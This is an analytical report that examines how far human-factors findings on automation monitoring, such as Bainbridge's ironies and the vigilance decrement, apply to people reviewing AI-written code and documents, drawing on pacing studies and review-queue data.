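# Where the process-control analogy breaks down for reviewers of AI-written work

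## The argument from plants and cockpits, and how it is applied to reviewers

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in the field have long studied people who look after automatic systems, such as technicians in chemical plant control rooms and airline pilots flying on autopilot. They have found that people who mostly watch a system lose some of the skill and attention they need when it fails.

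A similar job has now spread to offices and laboratories. Language models write code, reports, legal drafts, clinical notes and mathematical proofs, and many people who used to write these now spend much of their time checking them. Writers on AI often apply the older result to this newer job, usually citing Lisanne Bainbridge's five-page paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983). If the argument applies here too, human review protects people less than it seems to, and the protection weakens the longer they rely on the AI.

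In this report, an "operator" is someone who watches an automatic plant or aircraft and has to act if it fails. A "reviewer" is someone who decides whether to accept, return or reject a piece of AI-written work. The operator deals with a process that is still running, while the reviewer usually has a finished piece of work. Whether this difference matters depends on which steps of the argument need a running process.

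### What an operator does

In a manually controlled plant, operators read the instruments and adjust the process to keep its variables near known target values. Automatic control takes over most of this work. Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, pointed out that engineers automate whatever they can work out how to automate and give little thought to what is left for the operator, which can amount to "an arbitrary collection of tasks".

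Two tasks almost always remain for the operator of an automated process: monitoring, which means watching for signs that the process has gone wrong, and takeover, which means taking direct control while it is still running. An operator may call a more experienced colleague instead, but then the colleague has to take over. Takeover is demanding because the operator must steady the process by hand and also work out what has failed, in order to choose between recovering the plant and shutting it down.

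Experienced operators can move a process from one level to another by hand with few adjustments, and the output changes smoothly. When inexperienced operators try, the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that a formerly experienced operator who has been monitoring an automatic process may have become inexperienced again. When taking over from the automation, such an operator may make the output swing, and will then struggle to tell whether the fault or their own clumsy corrections are causing it.

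### The readiness argument

Bainbridge did not number her steps. Put in order, they run like this:

1. Automation leaves people to monitor the system and to step in when it fails.
2. Monitoring and stepping in both need knowledge that people gain, and keep, by doing the work.
3. Automation takes that practice away.
4. People attend poorly to a source of information on which little happens.
5. When operators do have to step in, time is short and the case is unusual.

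The conclusion is that operators are least able to do their job when it matters most. The name "readiness argument" distinguishes this argument from another in the same paper, which is about judgement and works differently.

The knowledge in premise 2 comes in two forms. The first, long-term knowledge, is an understanding of how the plant behaves and what it might do, which operators use to devise strategies for new situations. Bainbridge gave two reasons why watching does not maintain this knowledge. First, people recall efficiently only what they use often. Her example was a school subject that readers had once passed an exam in and not thought about since. Second, this kind of knowledge forms only through use, with feedback on whether a strategy worked, so classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. She reported a worry that automated plants depended on the skills of people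 who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills.

She calls the other form working storage, the operator's running picture of the process. Besides recent readings, it holds the results of predictions and decisions that the operator has already made and expects to need, such as that one tank will be full soon or that a heater is slow today. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automatic control has not had that time, and so acts on minimal information.

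The two forms of knowledge fail on different timescales, which loose use of the word "deskilling" can obscure. Long-term knowledge fades without regular practice. Working storage is missing whenever someone, expert or novice, has not been following the process. A short briefing or a look around can rebuild it, if there is time.

Automating the work almost by definition takes away operators' practice, as premise 3 says, though how fast their skill then fades is a separate and contested question. Operators seem to have felt the loss. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present through the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

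Premise 5 widens the gap between ability and demand. Operators usually take over because something is wrong with the process, so ordinary actions may not work. They should then be more skilled and less busy than average, but they are out of practice and busy correcting mistakes that a practised operator would not have made.

The five premises lead to two separate problems, so a rebuttal that removes one still leaves the other. Poor attention (premise 4) is enough to make an operator notice a failure late or miss it. Lost practice combined with an urgent, unusual case (premises 2, 3 and 5) is enough to make the takeover go badly, even when an alarm has gone off in good time.

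The review *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the paper three decades later, using case studies from three domains. It found that the ironies remained, although technology had become faster and more reliable.

### What Mackworth found

For the premise about attention, Bainbridge relied on experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their scopes for blips from German submarines. They had extensive training and strong motivation, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. At the request of the Royal Air Force, Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task, the Clock Test, in which a pointer moves around a dial in regular steps and the subject has to report the occasional double step.

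Psychologists call the fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter written with tank crews in mind, reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then declined more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. Later studies, with many different tasks, found that the decline is complete 20 to 35 minutes after the start and that at least half of it happens in the first 15 minutes.

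Bainbridge drew from it the much stronger conclusion that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible", because even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. That overstates the problem. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review by Dalhousie University psychologists of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from near 85 percent to about 75 percent. In the other two, it fell from around 70 percent to a little over 50 percent. Losses of that size would be alarming on a submarine patrol, but the decline was fairly gradual, and people still detected more than half the signals.

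Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment, a 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced the decrement.

The result is also hard to apply to reading because the laboratory tasks were mostly very simple, such as spotting a brighter flash among dim ones, and experiments with more complex tasks disagree. When one researcher had people watch three displays at once, performance fell from the first signal onward. Another group used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although their subjects missed many signals throughout. This literature alone therefore doesn't show how two hours with a long contract or a large code change affects detection.

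Researchers also disagree about what declines. It is well documented that watchers come to demand more certainty before reporting a signal. Researchers dispute whether watchers also become worse at telling signals from non-signals, partly because growing caution can look like failing perception in a task that produces almost no false alarms. The Dalhousie reviewers urge caution in applying measures of these changes to real settings that look little like the laboratory.

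The readiness argument requires only that people miss more when little happens and nothing breaks the monotony, not that sustained attention is impossible. For simple watching tasks, the evidence that people do miss more under these conditions is about as strong as any in experimental psychology.

Bainbridge also observed, independently of Mackworth's half-hour finding, that operators stop monitoring an automatic system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The lapse comes from the system's good track record and has little to do with how long the operator watches without a break, so a reviewer who never reads for thirty unbroken minutes can still stop checking effectively by the two-hundredth acceptable draft.

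### The impossible task

The paper's other argument would hold even if operators never grew bored or rusty. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the engineers can fully specify the decisions, the computer makes them faster than a person can, weighs more dimensions and applies more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge, at what Bainbridge called a meta-level, whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the engineers chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, the operator has no adequate standard for deciding which to accept. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

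That passage describes two obstacles, speed and competence. Slowing things down or keeping a record would help with speed, but extra time does not obviously help with competence. Even an operator fresh from a month on the simulator, wide awake and with a full picture of the plant, would be no better able to check the computer's decisions, so the remedies for the readiness argument, such as practice and breaks, do nothing here. She suggested constraining the machine. If a person must monitor the details of its decisions, the computer has to make them using methods and criteria, and at a rate, that the person can follow, even when this is not the most technically efficient method.

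The argument assumes that people who could not have made a decision cannot judge it either. That is plausible for a control system that balances dozens of variables every second, but much less plausible for, say, a proof that a computer can check line by line.

### The same premises for a reviewer

Restated for someone who reviews AI-written work, the readiness argument becomes:

1. AI leaves people to check the work and to deal with it when it is bad, by returning it, repairing it or doing it over.
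2. Checking and repairing both need knowledge that people gain, and keep, by producing such work themselves.
3. People who hand the work to an AI stop producing it.
4. People read less carefully when nearly everything they read is fine.
5. When the work is wrong, the reviewer has little time and the error is of an unfamiliar kind.

The conclusion then is that reviewers are least able to catch and repair errors in the cases where a human check matters most.

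Several words change meaning when the argument is applied to reviewers. In premise 2, an operator uses the same skill at running the plant to watch it and to take it over. A reviewer's production skill (the ability to do the work oneself) may be quite different from their reviewing skill (the ability to tell good work from bad). Many editors could not have written the books they improve. When reviewers delegate the work, they lose practice at producing it but get a great deal of practice at reviewing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what software practitioners write about the subject, reports that attentive review builds the reviewer's skill while shallow review limits it.

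Premise 4 has changed even more. Mackworth's subjects watched a display on which almost nothing happened, whereas a reviewer of AI-written code or prose has new material to read in every line, and only the errors are rare. The vigilance experiments do not show that a person reading dense, varied material behaves like a person watching a pointer. The observation about good track records applies more easily to reviewers, since it depends only on a long run of acceptable results.

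As for premise 5, a chemical reaction or a falling aircraft sets a deadline that no manager can move. When reviewers of documents are short of time, it is because of deadlines set by people and the length of the queue. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) centres its case on the queue, arguing that among researchers who build AI with AI, the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too hard for an expert to understand. The paper cites a prediction by the AI company Anthropic that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as its model Claude writes it. This time pressure is real, but an organisation creates it and could relieve it by accepting less output.

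Working storage has a fairly exact counterpart in review. A reviewer who has written the neighbouring parts of a program, or sat through the meetings behind a report, knows what has already been decided and what depends on it, while an expert who sees only the finished product does not. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) distinguishes this expert, who has not followed the situation, from a reviewer whose competence has deteriorated and from one who defers to the machine. All three may approve the same bad document. The first needs context and the second needs practice, but neither remedy will do much for a reviewer who has both and defers anyway.

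The impossible-task argument applies almost unchanged to code review. If a firm uses an AI because it writes better code than the staff do, it is unclear what standard the staff apply when they approve that code.

### Who carries the argument over

*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest early application of the process-control argument to generative AI. It describes a "production-to-evaluation shift", in which people who used to produce text or code now evaluate it, often without the context they would have had if they had produced it. Its central concept is situational awareness, which means perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding them and predicting what comes next. This concept overlaps heavily with working storage.

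Their evidence comes from user studies of early coding assistants. In one, programmers using GitHub Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than programmers using ordinary autocomplete, and those who did finish were no faster. Participants found AI-written code harder to debug because they had no intuition about where the bug might be. In another study, people faced with many suggestions coped by scanning for expected keywords or control structures. This fits the claim that evaluators lack a running picture of the work. Such studies provide little evidence about long-term loss of skill because they watch people for only a short time. The tools of 2022 were also far weaker than current ones, so the failure to save time is no longer reliable as a general finding. The difficulty of guessing where a bug is may still apply, because it comes from not having written the code and would remain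 if the code improved.

Simkute and colleagues also treat evaluating AI output as a kind of monitoring. The rest of the argument depends on this assumption, but they make it only in passing, writing of monitoring automation "like evaluating GenAI outputs", and of a shift to monitoring which is "in this case" a shift to evaluation. If they are right, the older literature applies directly to reviewing a finished document, but if reviewing is a different activity with some of the same weaknesses, each finding must be shown to apply. The paper's conclusion is also narrower than the one people often attach to it. It concerns lost productivity, and a reviewer can waste an afternoon on AI output without missing a single error.

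In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) report on their MIT group's 2023–2025 study of more than twenty companies, mostly large established firms, in healthcare and life sciences, retail, finance and manufacturing. Where companies deployed generative AI, workers moved from carrying out tasks towards supervising them. The report calls this supervisory control, the term human factors researchers use for the work of pilots and utility control room operators, and notes that such tasks are relatively new in law and medicine. For example, a lawyer who used to search contracts for similar clauses now reviews what the AI found, and a doctor checks a note that software has drafted from a recording of the visit.

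This is good evidence for premise 1, that automation leaves people to check. For premise 2, the report gives the example of a life sciences company where staff draw on many fields of expertise to assemble compliance documents for drug approvals. The report's argument is that a novice could not safely use an AI tool for this because they couldn't validate its output, while a more experienced person could check and adjust it. This supports the need for domain knowledge but does not show that reviewing erodes it. The study was also not designed to measure how many errors the new supervisors catch, and its interviews were often with managers and less often with the people doing the checking. Armstrong and Shah draw a milder conclusion than most. They see research on supervisory control as a guide to designing better jobs, and they point out that some supervisory jobs, such as running a nuclear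 plant, are interesting and well paid.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), makes the strongest version of the claim. Agents are AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, and the people who use them must approve actions, follow plans and judge results. They argue that extended use erodes the critical thinking this requires, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite experienced developers who treat an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and who assume that code is correct once it passes its tests. They add a step with no counterpart in the 1983 paper, since a chemical plant does not learn from its operators' inattention. If developers train AI systems on user approvals, careless approvals teach the systems to produce work that invites careless approval.

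How far this argument applies to reviewers is less clear than the slogan suggests. Mitchell and colleagues hold that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, so people must assess what agents do while they are doing it. The overseer they describe is therefore much more like an operator than like someone reading a finished report. They make this distinction themselves when they answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that evaluating a returned document is not comparable to keeping track of a multi-step plan as it executes in real time. Yet one of the remedies they recommend is batch review, in which the agent completes a unit of work and then shows all its changes together. This in effect turns the operator into a reviewer, so they must think that a reviewer is in some respects better off.

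### Who doubts it

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI coding systems, grades its sources. It uses the 1983 paper as the only support for a paragraph on keeping human skills alive, and files it under "directional evidence", noting that the evidence is industrial and predates AI, and that its application to code review is by analogy. That grade seems fair. The paper is a tightly reasoned commentary on other people's studies of plants and flight decks, with no experiment of its own, and it can support claims about code review only to the extent that the jobs are alike.

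Human factors researchers Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) raise the more specific doubt in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, published in their field's own journal, *Ergonomics*. The classical effects of automation were found exclusively in trained operators working in bounded domains. One is that the more an automatic system does when it works, the worse people perform when it fails. This is called the "lumberjack effect", after the rule that bigger trees fall harder. By contrast, nearly a billion untrained people use generative AI, for tasks in any domain. It also automates all four stages into which the field divides a task: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and specifying the action. Pak and colleagues consider it an open empirical question whether the old effects persist, intensify or change into something else under these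 conditions.

The doubt is stronger for some reviewers of AI output than for others. Someone with no legal training who asks a chatbot to draft a will is far outside the conditions the old evidence covers. Premise 2 applies from the first day, because this person never had the knowledge needed to check the will. Premise 3 doesn't apply, since there was no practice to take away. They may well approve a bad will, but a loss of readiness wouldn't explain it. A software engineer reviewing changes to a program she has maintained for years is trained and works in a bounded domain, which are the two conditions under which the classical effects appeared. For her, the open question is mainly whether reading finished work is enough like watching a running process.

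The evidence is mixed even for the skill-loss premise, which seems the safest one to apply to reviewers. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) call aviation the best-established template for skill loss, but treat the evidence from people who work with generative AI as unresolved.

### Which differences count

Reviewers and operators differ in many ways, but most of the differences, such as reviewers being able to work from home, don't affect the argument. A difference matters only if it changes a premise, the conclusion or the remedy. It may make a premise false, weaker or stronger for reviewers. It may leave the premises alone but change the conclusion, for instance if a lapse that would be disastrous for an operator does little harm when a reviewer makes it. Or it may leave reviewers as unready as operators but give them a remedy that operators lack.

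This test comes from the argument itself. Bainbridge wrote that the right recommendation in a particular case would depend on the size and complexity of the process, how fast it changes, how quickly and how often the process or its automatic control fails, how much the product and the environment vary, how simple and costly shutdown is, and the qualities of the operator.

She also described what happens when some of these conditions differ. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, she recommended shutting down automatically, so that nobody needs to be ready to take over. Where alarms are frequent throughout the day, operators get a lot of experience controlling and thinking about the process as part of their normal work, so the premise about lost practice fails. The systems that most need expensive training are therefore the most successful ones, because their operators rarely have to intervene.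 She closed by remarking that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective under it, so a job without such pressure would undercut premise 5.

Nearly every item on the list is different for a reviewer. A finished document does not change while someone reads it. The work may be wrong constantly or almost never, depending on the model and the task. Two good reports on the same question can look nothing alike, so the product varies far more than a batch of chemicals does. Rejecting a draft usually costs less than stopping a refinery.

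Her two settings already differ widely on these scales. A plant operator can often stop the process and think, while a pilot has to keep the aircraft flying. Some failures in a pressurised water reactor develop within seconds, too fast for any person to help. She wanted a reliable automatic response to those failures, and thought the reactor should not be built if no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

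## Reviewing at one's own pace

Work is self-paced when the person doing it chooses the speed, and machine-paced when a machine or process sets it. Most review is self-paced, because a document such as a draft contract, unlike a reactor fault, can be left until someone is ready to read it, and then read with no time limit per page.

"Reviewing at one's own pace" covers three separate advantages. Self-paced reviewers may have more time for each item. They also control when to move on, so they can spend ten minutes on an odd clause and ten seconds on a standard one. Finally, the text stays available, so they can return to page 3 after reading page 40, pass the document to a colleague, or read only a sample of it. People often get one of these advantages without the others. Slowing down an assembly line gives its inspectors more time but no control over when to move on. A reviewer who has ten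 minutes to approve a long report still has the text available, but has little of the other two advantages.

### Why pace might change the argument

Without the short deadline in premise 5, Bainbridge herself seems to oppose the argument, since she closes by remarking that people solve problems well when they are not under time pressure. Her only evidence for that remark was the ingenuity of the researchers whose proposals she had just reviewed, but her account of takeover gives a better reason why time would help. She thought operators could manage a shutdown by hand if the process could run on for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. A reviewer usually has that time, and one who has not followed a project can read the neighbouring code, or phone the person who commissioned the report, before deciding.

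Reviewers also avoid some of the operator's other problems. Hesitating over a paragraph does not make it worse, whereas an out-of-practice operator's corrections can make the process worse. Having time also removes the speed obstacle in the impossible-task argument, but not the competence obstacle.

The fixed text matters most when attention lapses. In Mackworth's Clock Test, a subject whose mind wandered for a second missed the double step for good, and nobody can rerun a plant emergency with a second operator to see what the first one missed. But a false sentence on page 12 is still there on the second reading, and a second reader can find it. The English breast screening programme relies on a second reader too. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes how two experts examine each woman's mammograms (X-ray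 images of the breast) and arbitration settles their disagreements, although at most centres the second expert could see what the first had decided.

In its strongest form, the argument is that self-pacing removes the time limit in premise 5 and lets reviewers repair the lapses in premise 4. This depends on people using control over their pace well, and on reviewers having that control.

### What the pacing experiments found

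Most comparisons of self-pacing and machine-pacing come from industrial inspection, with people looking for defects in small pictures. In 1975 McFarling and Heimstra had subjects inspect 255 slides of printed circuits. For half of the subjects, a machine changed the slides over a 52-minute session, or about 12 seconds a slide. The others changed the slides themselves and were asked to try to finish in the same time. According to Schlegel and Beneke's *A Study of Self-Paced and Machine-Paced Inspection* (1986), the self-paced group found more defects and rated the task less uncomfortable. If they kept roughly to the target, they had about as much time overall as the other group, so the gain probably came from choosing how long to look at each slide.

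Eskew and Riche (1982), in *Pacing and Locus of Control in Quality Control Inspection*, tried to separate the effect of controlling the pace from the effect of time. Their subjects scanned electrical diagrams in pairs. One member of each pair could press a button to hold back the next diagram, and the other saw the diagrams at the same rate but could not control it, so any difference between them had to come from control. Schlegel and Beneke report that the self-paced subjects did better, but in the original abstract Eskew and Riche report that the effect of pacing depended on personality, specifically on whether people believe that they control what happens to them. Among self-paced subjects, those who believed this wanted more evidence before calling something a defect, and so raised fewer false alarms than those who did not. Among machine-paced subjects, those who believed it raised more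 false alarms. This result concerns how readily subjects called something a defect, and does not show that control makes defects easier to see.

Patel's dissertation, *The metacognition of attention* (2020), provides better evidence for control. It used the same paired design with tests of sustained attention. Subjects who started each trial when they felt ready outperformed partners who got the same timing without choosing it, and a further experiment repeated the result. The advantage shrank when subjects had a second task to do at the same time. Breaks helped a little just afterwards, whether the subject or the experimenter chose them, but did not improve performance over the whole session. Patel concluded that the benefits are "real but limited to very short durations". People therefore seem able to wait out a momentary lapse, but there is little evidence here that they can manage their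 attention across an afternoon.

Schlegel and Beneke's own experiment used twelve psychology students, six in each group. They judged computer displays showing a cross made of letter I's among scattered zeros. In about half the displays, the cross was faulty: it sat one position off centre, had one arm too long, or had a T in place of an I. Self-paced subjects were right 94 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for machine-paced subjects who saw each display for one second and 85 percent when they saw it for half a second. The self-paced group took 1.1 seconds on average, barely longer than the slower machine pace, and the researchers found no difference between self-paced and machine-paced inspection once people had enough time. With six people in a group, though, a real four-point advantage could easily go undetected.

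Nearly all of the self-paced group's advantage came on the harder task, where its subjects chose to take longer. When subjects looked for a single kind of flaw, the self-paced group scored 96 percent and the one-second group 95. When they looked for all three kinds, the self-paced group slowed to about 1.4 seconds per item and scored 92 percent, against 86 for the one-second group. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time per document can't take longer on harder ones. But the experiment is tiny, and its items took about a second each, so it is weak evidence about reading a contract.

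### People speed up without anyone pushing them

Self-pacing has a weakness in longer sessions. Ghylin, Drury and colleagues (2007), in *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, analysed data on 66 working airport screeners who searched simulated X-ray images of carry-on bags without breaks for four hours or 1,000 images, whichever came first. Each screener decided when to stop looking at a bag. As the hours passed they stopped sooner, and by the third hour they were catching fewer threats than in the first. They also raised fewer false alarms, and their ability to tell a threat from a harmless object did not change. The researchers split each response time into searching and everything else, and found that the time spent searching had shrunk. The size of the drop in detection is not public, because the researchers multiplied the detection figures by an arbitrary constant for security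 reasons.

Without a clock, a person stops when they think they have looked enough. *Metacognitive monitoring* is the psychologists' term for judging one's own performance in this way, and *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection* notes that little is known about how well such judgements match actual performance when people set their own time limits. The screeners' sense of "enough" drifted downward over the day. (People also stop early when targets are rare, which is a separate effect.)

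The breast screening study, by far the largest, suggests the opposite. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues followed 360 experts reading mammograms from more than a million women in ordinary clinical practice. The experts chose how long to look at each case and when to take a break. As they read up to 200 cases without a break, the share of cancers they found did not measurably change. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 percent, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. They also sped up, from about 74 seconds a case to 55. In half of the original trial, the two experts read each batch in opposite orders and both showed the same pattern, so the fall in recalls was not due to easier cases coming later.

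Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest several reasons why their experts kept up their performance when Mackworth's observers did not. A tumour does not vanish from the image after a moment, readers can look for as long as they need and choose their own breaks, and they care about finding disease. The study had no machine-paced group, so it cannot show how much each of these contributed.

Both groups of professionals sped up, but only the airport screeners lost detections. The difference may be due to how much time they had to spare. A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, found that detected cancers fell by about 5 percent over the first 100 cases of a session, and attributed 17 percent of the fall to faster reading. English readers spent longer on each case than Norwegian ones, so speeding up may have reduced their detections less. In another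 airport study, 22 screeners controlled their own timing. Their performance held up fairly well over time when the workload was low or moderate, but declined when it was high. The numbers are small, but they suggest that control over pace protects people mainly when they have time to spare.

### Do reviewers have any slack?

In *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog series on Bainbridge's paper, Uwe Friedrichsen concedes that a plant operator may have only seconds to prevent an accident, while someone checking AI output in an office usually has more time. He gives two reasons why office workers may still be in nearly the same position. Companies adopt AI to get work done faster than people could do it, so a person who has to understand everything the AI produces must do so at "superhuman speed", or output falls back to human speed. Companies also tend to keep their staff rushed and stressed,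 which in his view lets people make quick decisions but prevents deeper analysis.

His point about speed is mostly arithmetic, and he slightly overstates it. Checking work is often quicker than producing it, so a firm that insists on proper review could still end up faster than it was before, though not as fast as the AI. His claim about stress generalises about company culture, and he offers no data for it. He rightly advises readers to ask how strict the time limits are in their own setting.

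One of his examples shows that a text can stay unchanged during review without helping the reviewer much. Coding agents often write a plan and wait for a person to approve it. The plans commonly run past 50 or 100 lines, sometimes to several hundred, and the one bad step may come after line 123. The developer can spend an hour on the plan, but the agent does nothing during that hour, and the developer is using the agent to save time.

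The pressure is easier to see with numbers. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on limiting the flow of AI output into institutions such as patent offices, writes the constraint as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L is the time a proper review of one item takes, and C is the reviewing time available. Suppose that a team's AI tools produce 40 items a day, each item needs 30 minutes, and the team has one reviewer with six hours a day for reviewing. Proper review would take 20 hours. The reviewer has 30 percent of that, enough for 12 items. Something has to give:

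| What gives | What happens each day |
|---|---|
| Waiting time | The reviewer reads 12 items and 28 join the backlog |
| Depth | The reviewer reads all 40, at 9 minutes each |
| Coverage | The reviewer reads 12 and the team accepts 28 unread |
| Staffing | The team needs four reviewers |
| Output | The team accepts only 12 items from the AI |

After five days the backlog holds 140 items, and a new item at the back of the queue waits almost twelve working days. Most teams will not tolerate that for long, so unless they add reviewers or cut output, they end up reading each item faster or reading fewer items. Which is better depends on how much a quick reading catches. Reading all 40 items for nine minutes each finds more bad ones than reading a random 12 for half an hour each only if the quick reading catches more than 30 percent of what the full one would. If the reviewer can guess which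 items are risky and choose the 12 accordingly, the quick reading has to catch an even larger share.

Hiring works for a while. Four reviewers can handle 48 items a day, but if the number of items grows by 30 percent a year, they will be overloaded again in about eight months. Naito proves that when the load grows at a compound rate and reviewing capacity grows by a fixed amount each year, the load eventually exceeds capacity. At 30 percent growth, doubling capacity at the outset delays this by only 2.6 years. The growth rate is an assumption, and Naito calls the constraint itself an uncalibrated hypothesis. The argument also concerns institutions that anyone can submit work to, whereas a firm whose own staff run the AI can run it less.

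Patent examination suggests that controlling when to turn the page does not make up for having fewer hours to review. Examiners read documents, can linger on any page, and have no alarms to answer, but their employer sets the number of hours for each application. Naito cites research on examiners who got fewer hours per application when they were promoted. After promotion they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

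### Review queues in 2025 and 2026

Software offers the most data, because public projects record when someone opens, discusses and accepts each proposed change (a pull request). These records give some support to the worry about overload but are harder to interpret than they look.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 repeat reviewers of AI agents' pull requests across 11,429 reviews. As the reviewers gained experience, the time before a review came back rose about 3.5-fold, the effort they put into comments on individual lines fell by 22 percent, and their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points. The study's interpretation is that changes waited longer in the queue while reviewers spent less time inspecting them. Three findings count against the alternative explanation that the agents improved: the trend followed each reviewer's experience rather than the calendar, the typical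 size of the changes stayed flat, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. Still, reviewers may have learned what the agents were good at and stopped commenting on things that didn't matter.

The practitioner study *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* includes an analysis of public projects that seems to show human oversight recovering. In mid-2025, more than half of accepted agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for human-written ones. But in 40.1 percent of cases, the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5 percent for human-written changes. How agent-written code compares with human-written code therefore depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer or as an author checking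 their own work.

Figures for speed are no easier to use. The same analysis found that projects accept agent-written changes several times faster than human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster acceptance in every quarter it covered, but the effect size was negligible. A study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. None of these figures measures reading time. A change that sat in a queue for two days may have been read for three minutes, and one accepted within the hour may have been read for forty. The data therefore can't show whether reviewers are closer to the 30-minute or the 9-minute row of the queue example.

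Practitioners describe something like the 9-minute row. One, quoted in *3100 Opinions*, says an engineer with 200 AI-written changes to review in a sprint (a work cycle of a few weeks) is "skimming, not reading". People who blog about code review are probably not typical, and some of them sell review tools, so this is weak evidence of how common skimming is, but it does show how the pressure works when it occurs.

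A conference can recruit enough reviewers to keep up with rising submissions and still leave the people who help decide which papers to accept with less time for each one. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* compares submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, with the conference's staffing. Submissions rose by 59.8 percent between the 2024 and 2025 editions, from 7,262 to 11,603. The list of reviewers more than doubled in the first year of a rule that drew authors into reviewing, so the number of reviewers per paper rose. The rule did not cover area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make the decisions. Their number grew by only 31.9 percent, and submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. If a chair's total hours stayed the same, the time for each paper fell by about 18 percent. The lists do not record hours, and the figures do not show how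 much of the growth in submissions came from AI.

### When the reviewer controls the queue

Open-source maintainers can refuse to look at a submission, an option examiners and area chairs mostly lack. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about AI-written pull requests. Respondents were willing to spend time on one if it was limited in scope, came with reasons and evidence of testing, and had a person behind it who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Otherwise, they were more likely to put it off or reject it. Projects have started to write such conditions down. In one study the survey cites, 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories had a policy on AI contributions, and about three-quarters of those policies required human involvement. Outside software, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month in 2026.

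A plant operator cannot make the plant produce fewer events until tomorrow. A reviewer who can turn work away before reading it, or leave it unread, does set the pace, so the half of premise 5 that concerns time mostly fails for that reviewer. But refusing work often disadvantages newcomers. Another study that Rahman and colleagues cite estimated that the acceptance rate for one-time contributors was about 18 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

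In the queue example, whether the reviewer sets the pace depends on what happens to the thirteenth item of the day. If it waits and nobody blames the reviewer, the work is self-paced in the sense that helps. If the team accepts it anyway, or a manager asks why the queue is so long, the AI's output sets the pace much as a conveyor belt would, and the premise still holds even though the documents don't move. Many employees who review for a living are probably somewhere between these two cases. AI agents that act while they run can bring back deadlines that no manager can move.

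Extra time does not help with the other half of premise 5, the unfamiliar error, unless the reviewer knows enough to recognise it. It does not restore lost practice (premise 3) either, since an engineer who has not written code for two years is just as rusty when reading slowly. It does let a reviewer rebuild their missing understanding of a project, which helps with part of premise 2. It helps only partly with attention (premise 4). Rereading can catch what a reviewer missed in a lapse, but the airport screeners' lapses came from stopping too soon, and someone who is satisfied with a first reading has no reason to start a second.

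## How often the work is wrong

A well-run plant rarely fails, but people who work with AI have often run into several errors a day. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of an entirely AI-written codebase, found errors in roughly one in four or five of the AI's responses during development. Checkable factual statements were wrong about 1 time in 18, and proposed code fixes were wrong more often. AI systems graded the responses, and their verdicts matched human ones 93 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the kind of statement.

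On other tasks, errors are already rare. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI model draft 140 short briefs with figures from company filings, and an automatic check against the filings found no mistakes. How often a reviewer encounters an error therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and an engineer who also checks quarterly figures could face both extremes in one afternoon.

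### What frequent errors do for a reviewer

Bainbridge's exception for plants with frequent alarms, where operators stay in practice, also covers a lot of AI-assisted programming. At the rate in *Between the Commits*, a developer who reads 40 responses a day will see eight to ten faulty ones. Premise 4, about poor attention when little happens, hardly applies to this developer, who won't get a long enough run of good results to stop checking. Premise 3, about lost practice, is weaker too, because someone has to work out what is wrong with each faulty response and often repair it.

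The benefit depends on finding the errors, because a developer who approves a bad fix and never learns that it was bad will count it as a success.

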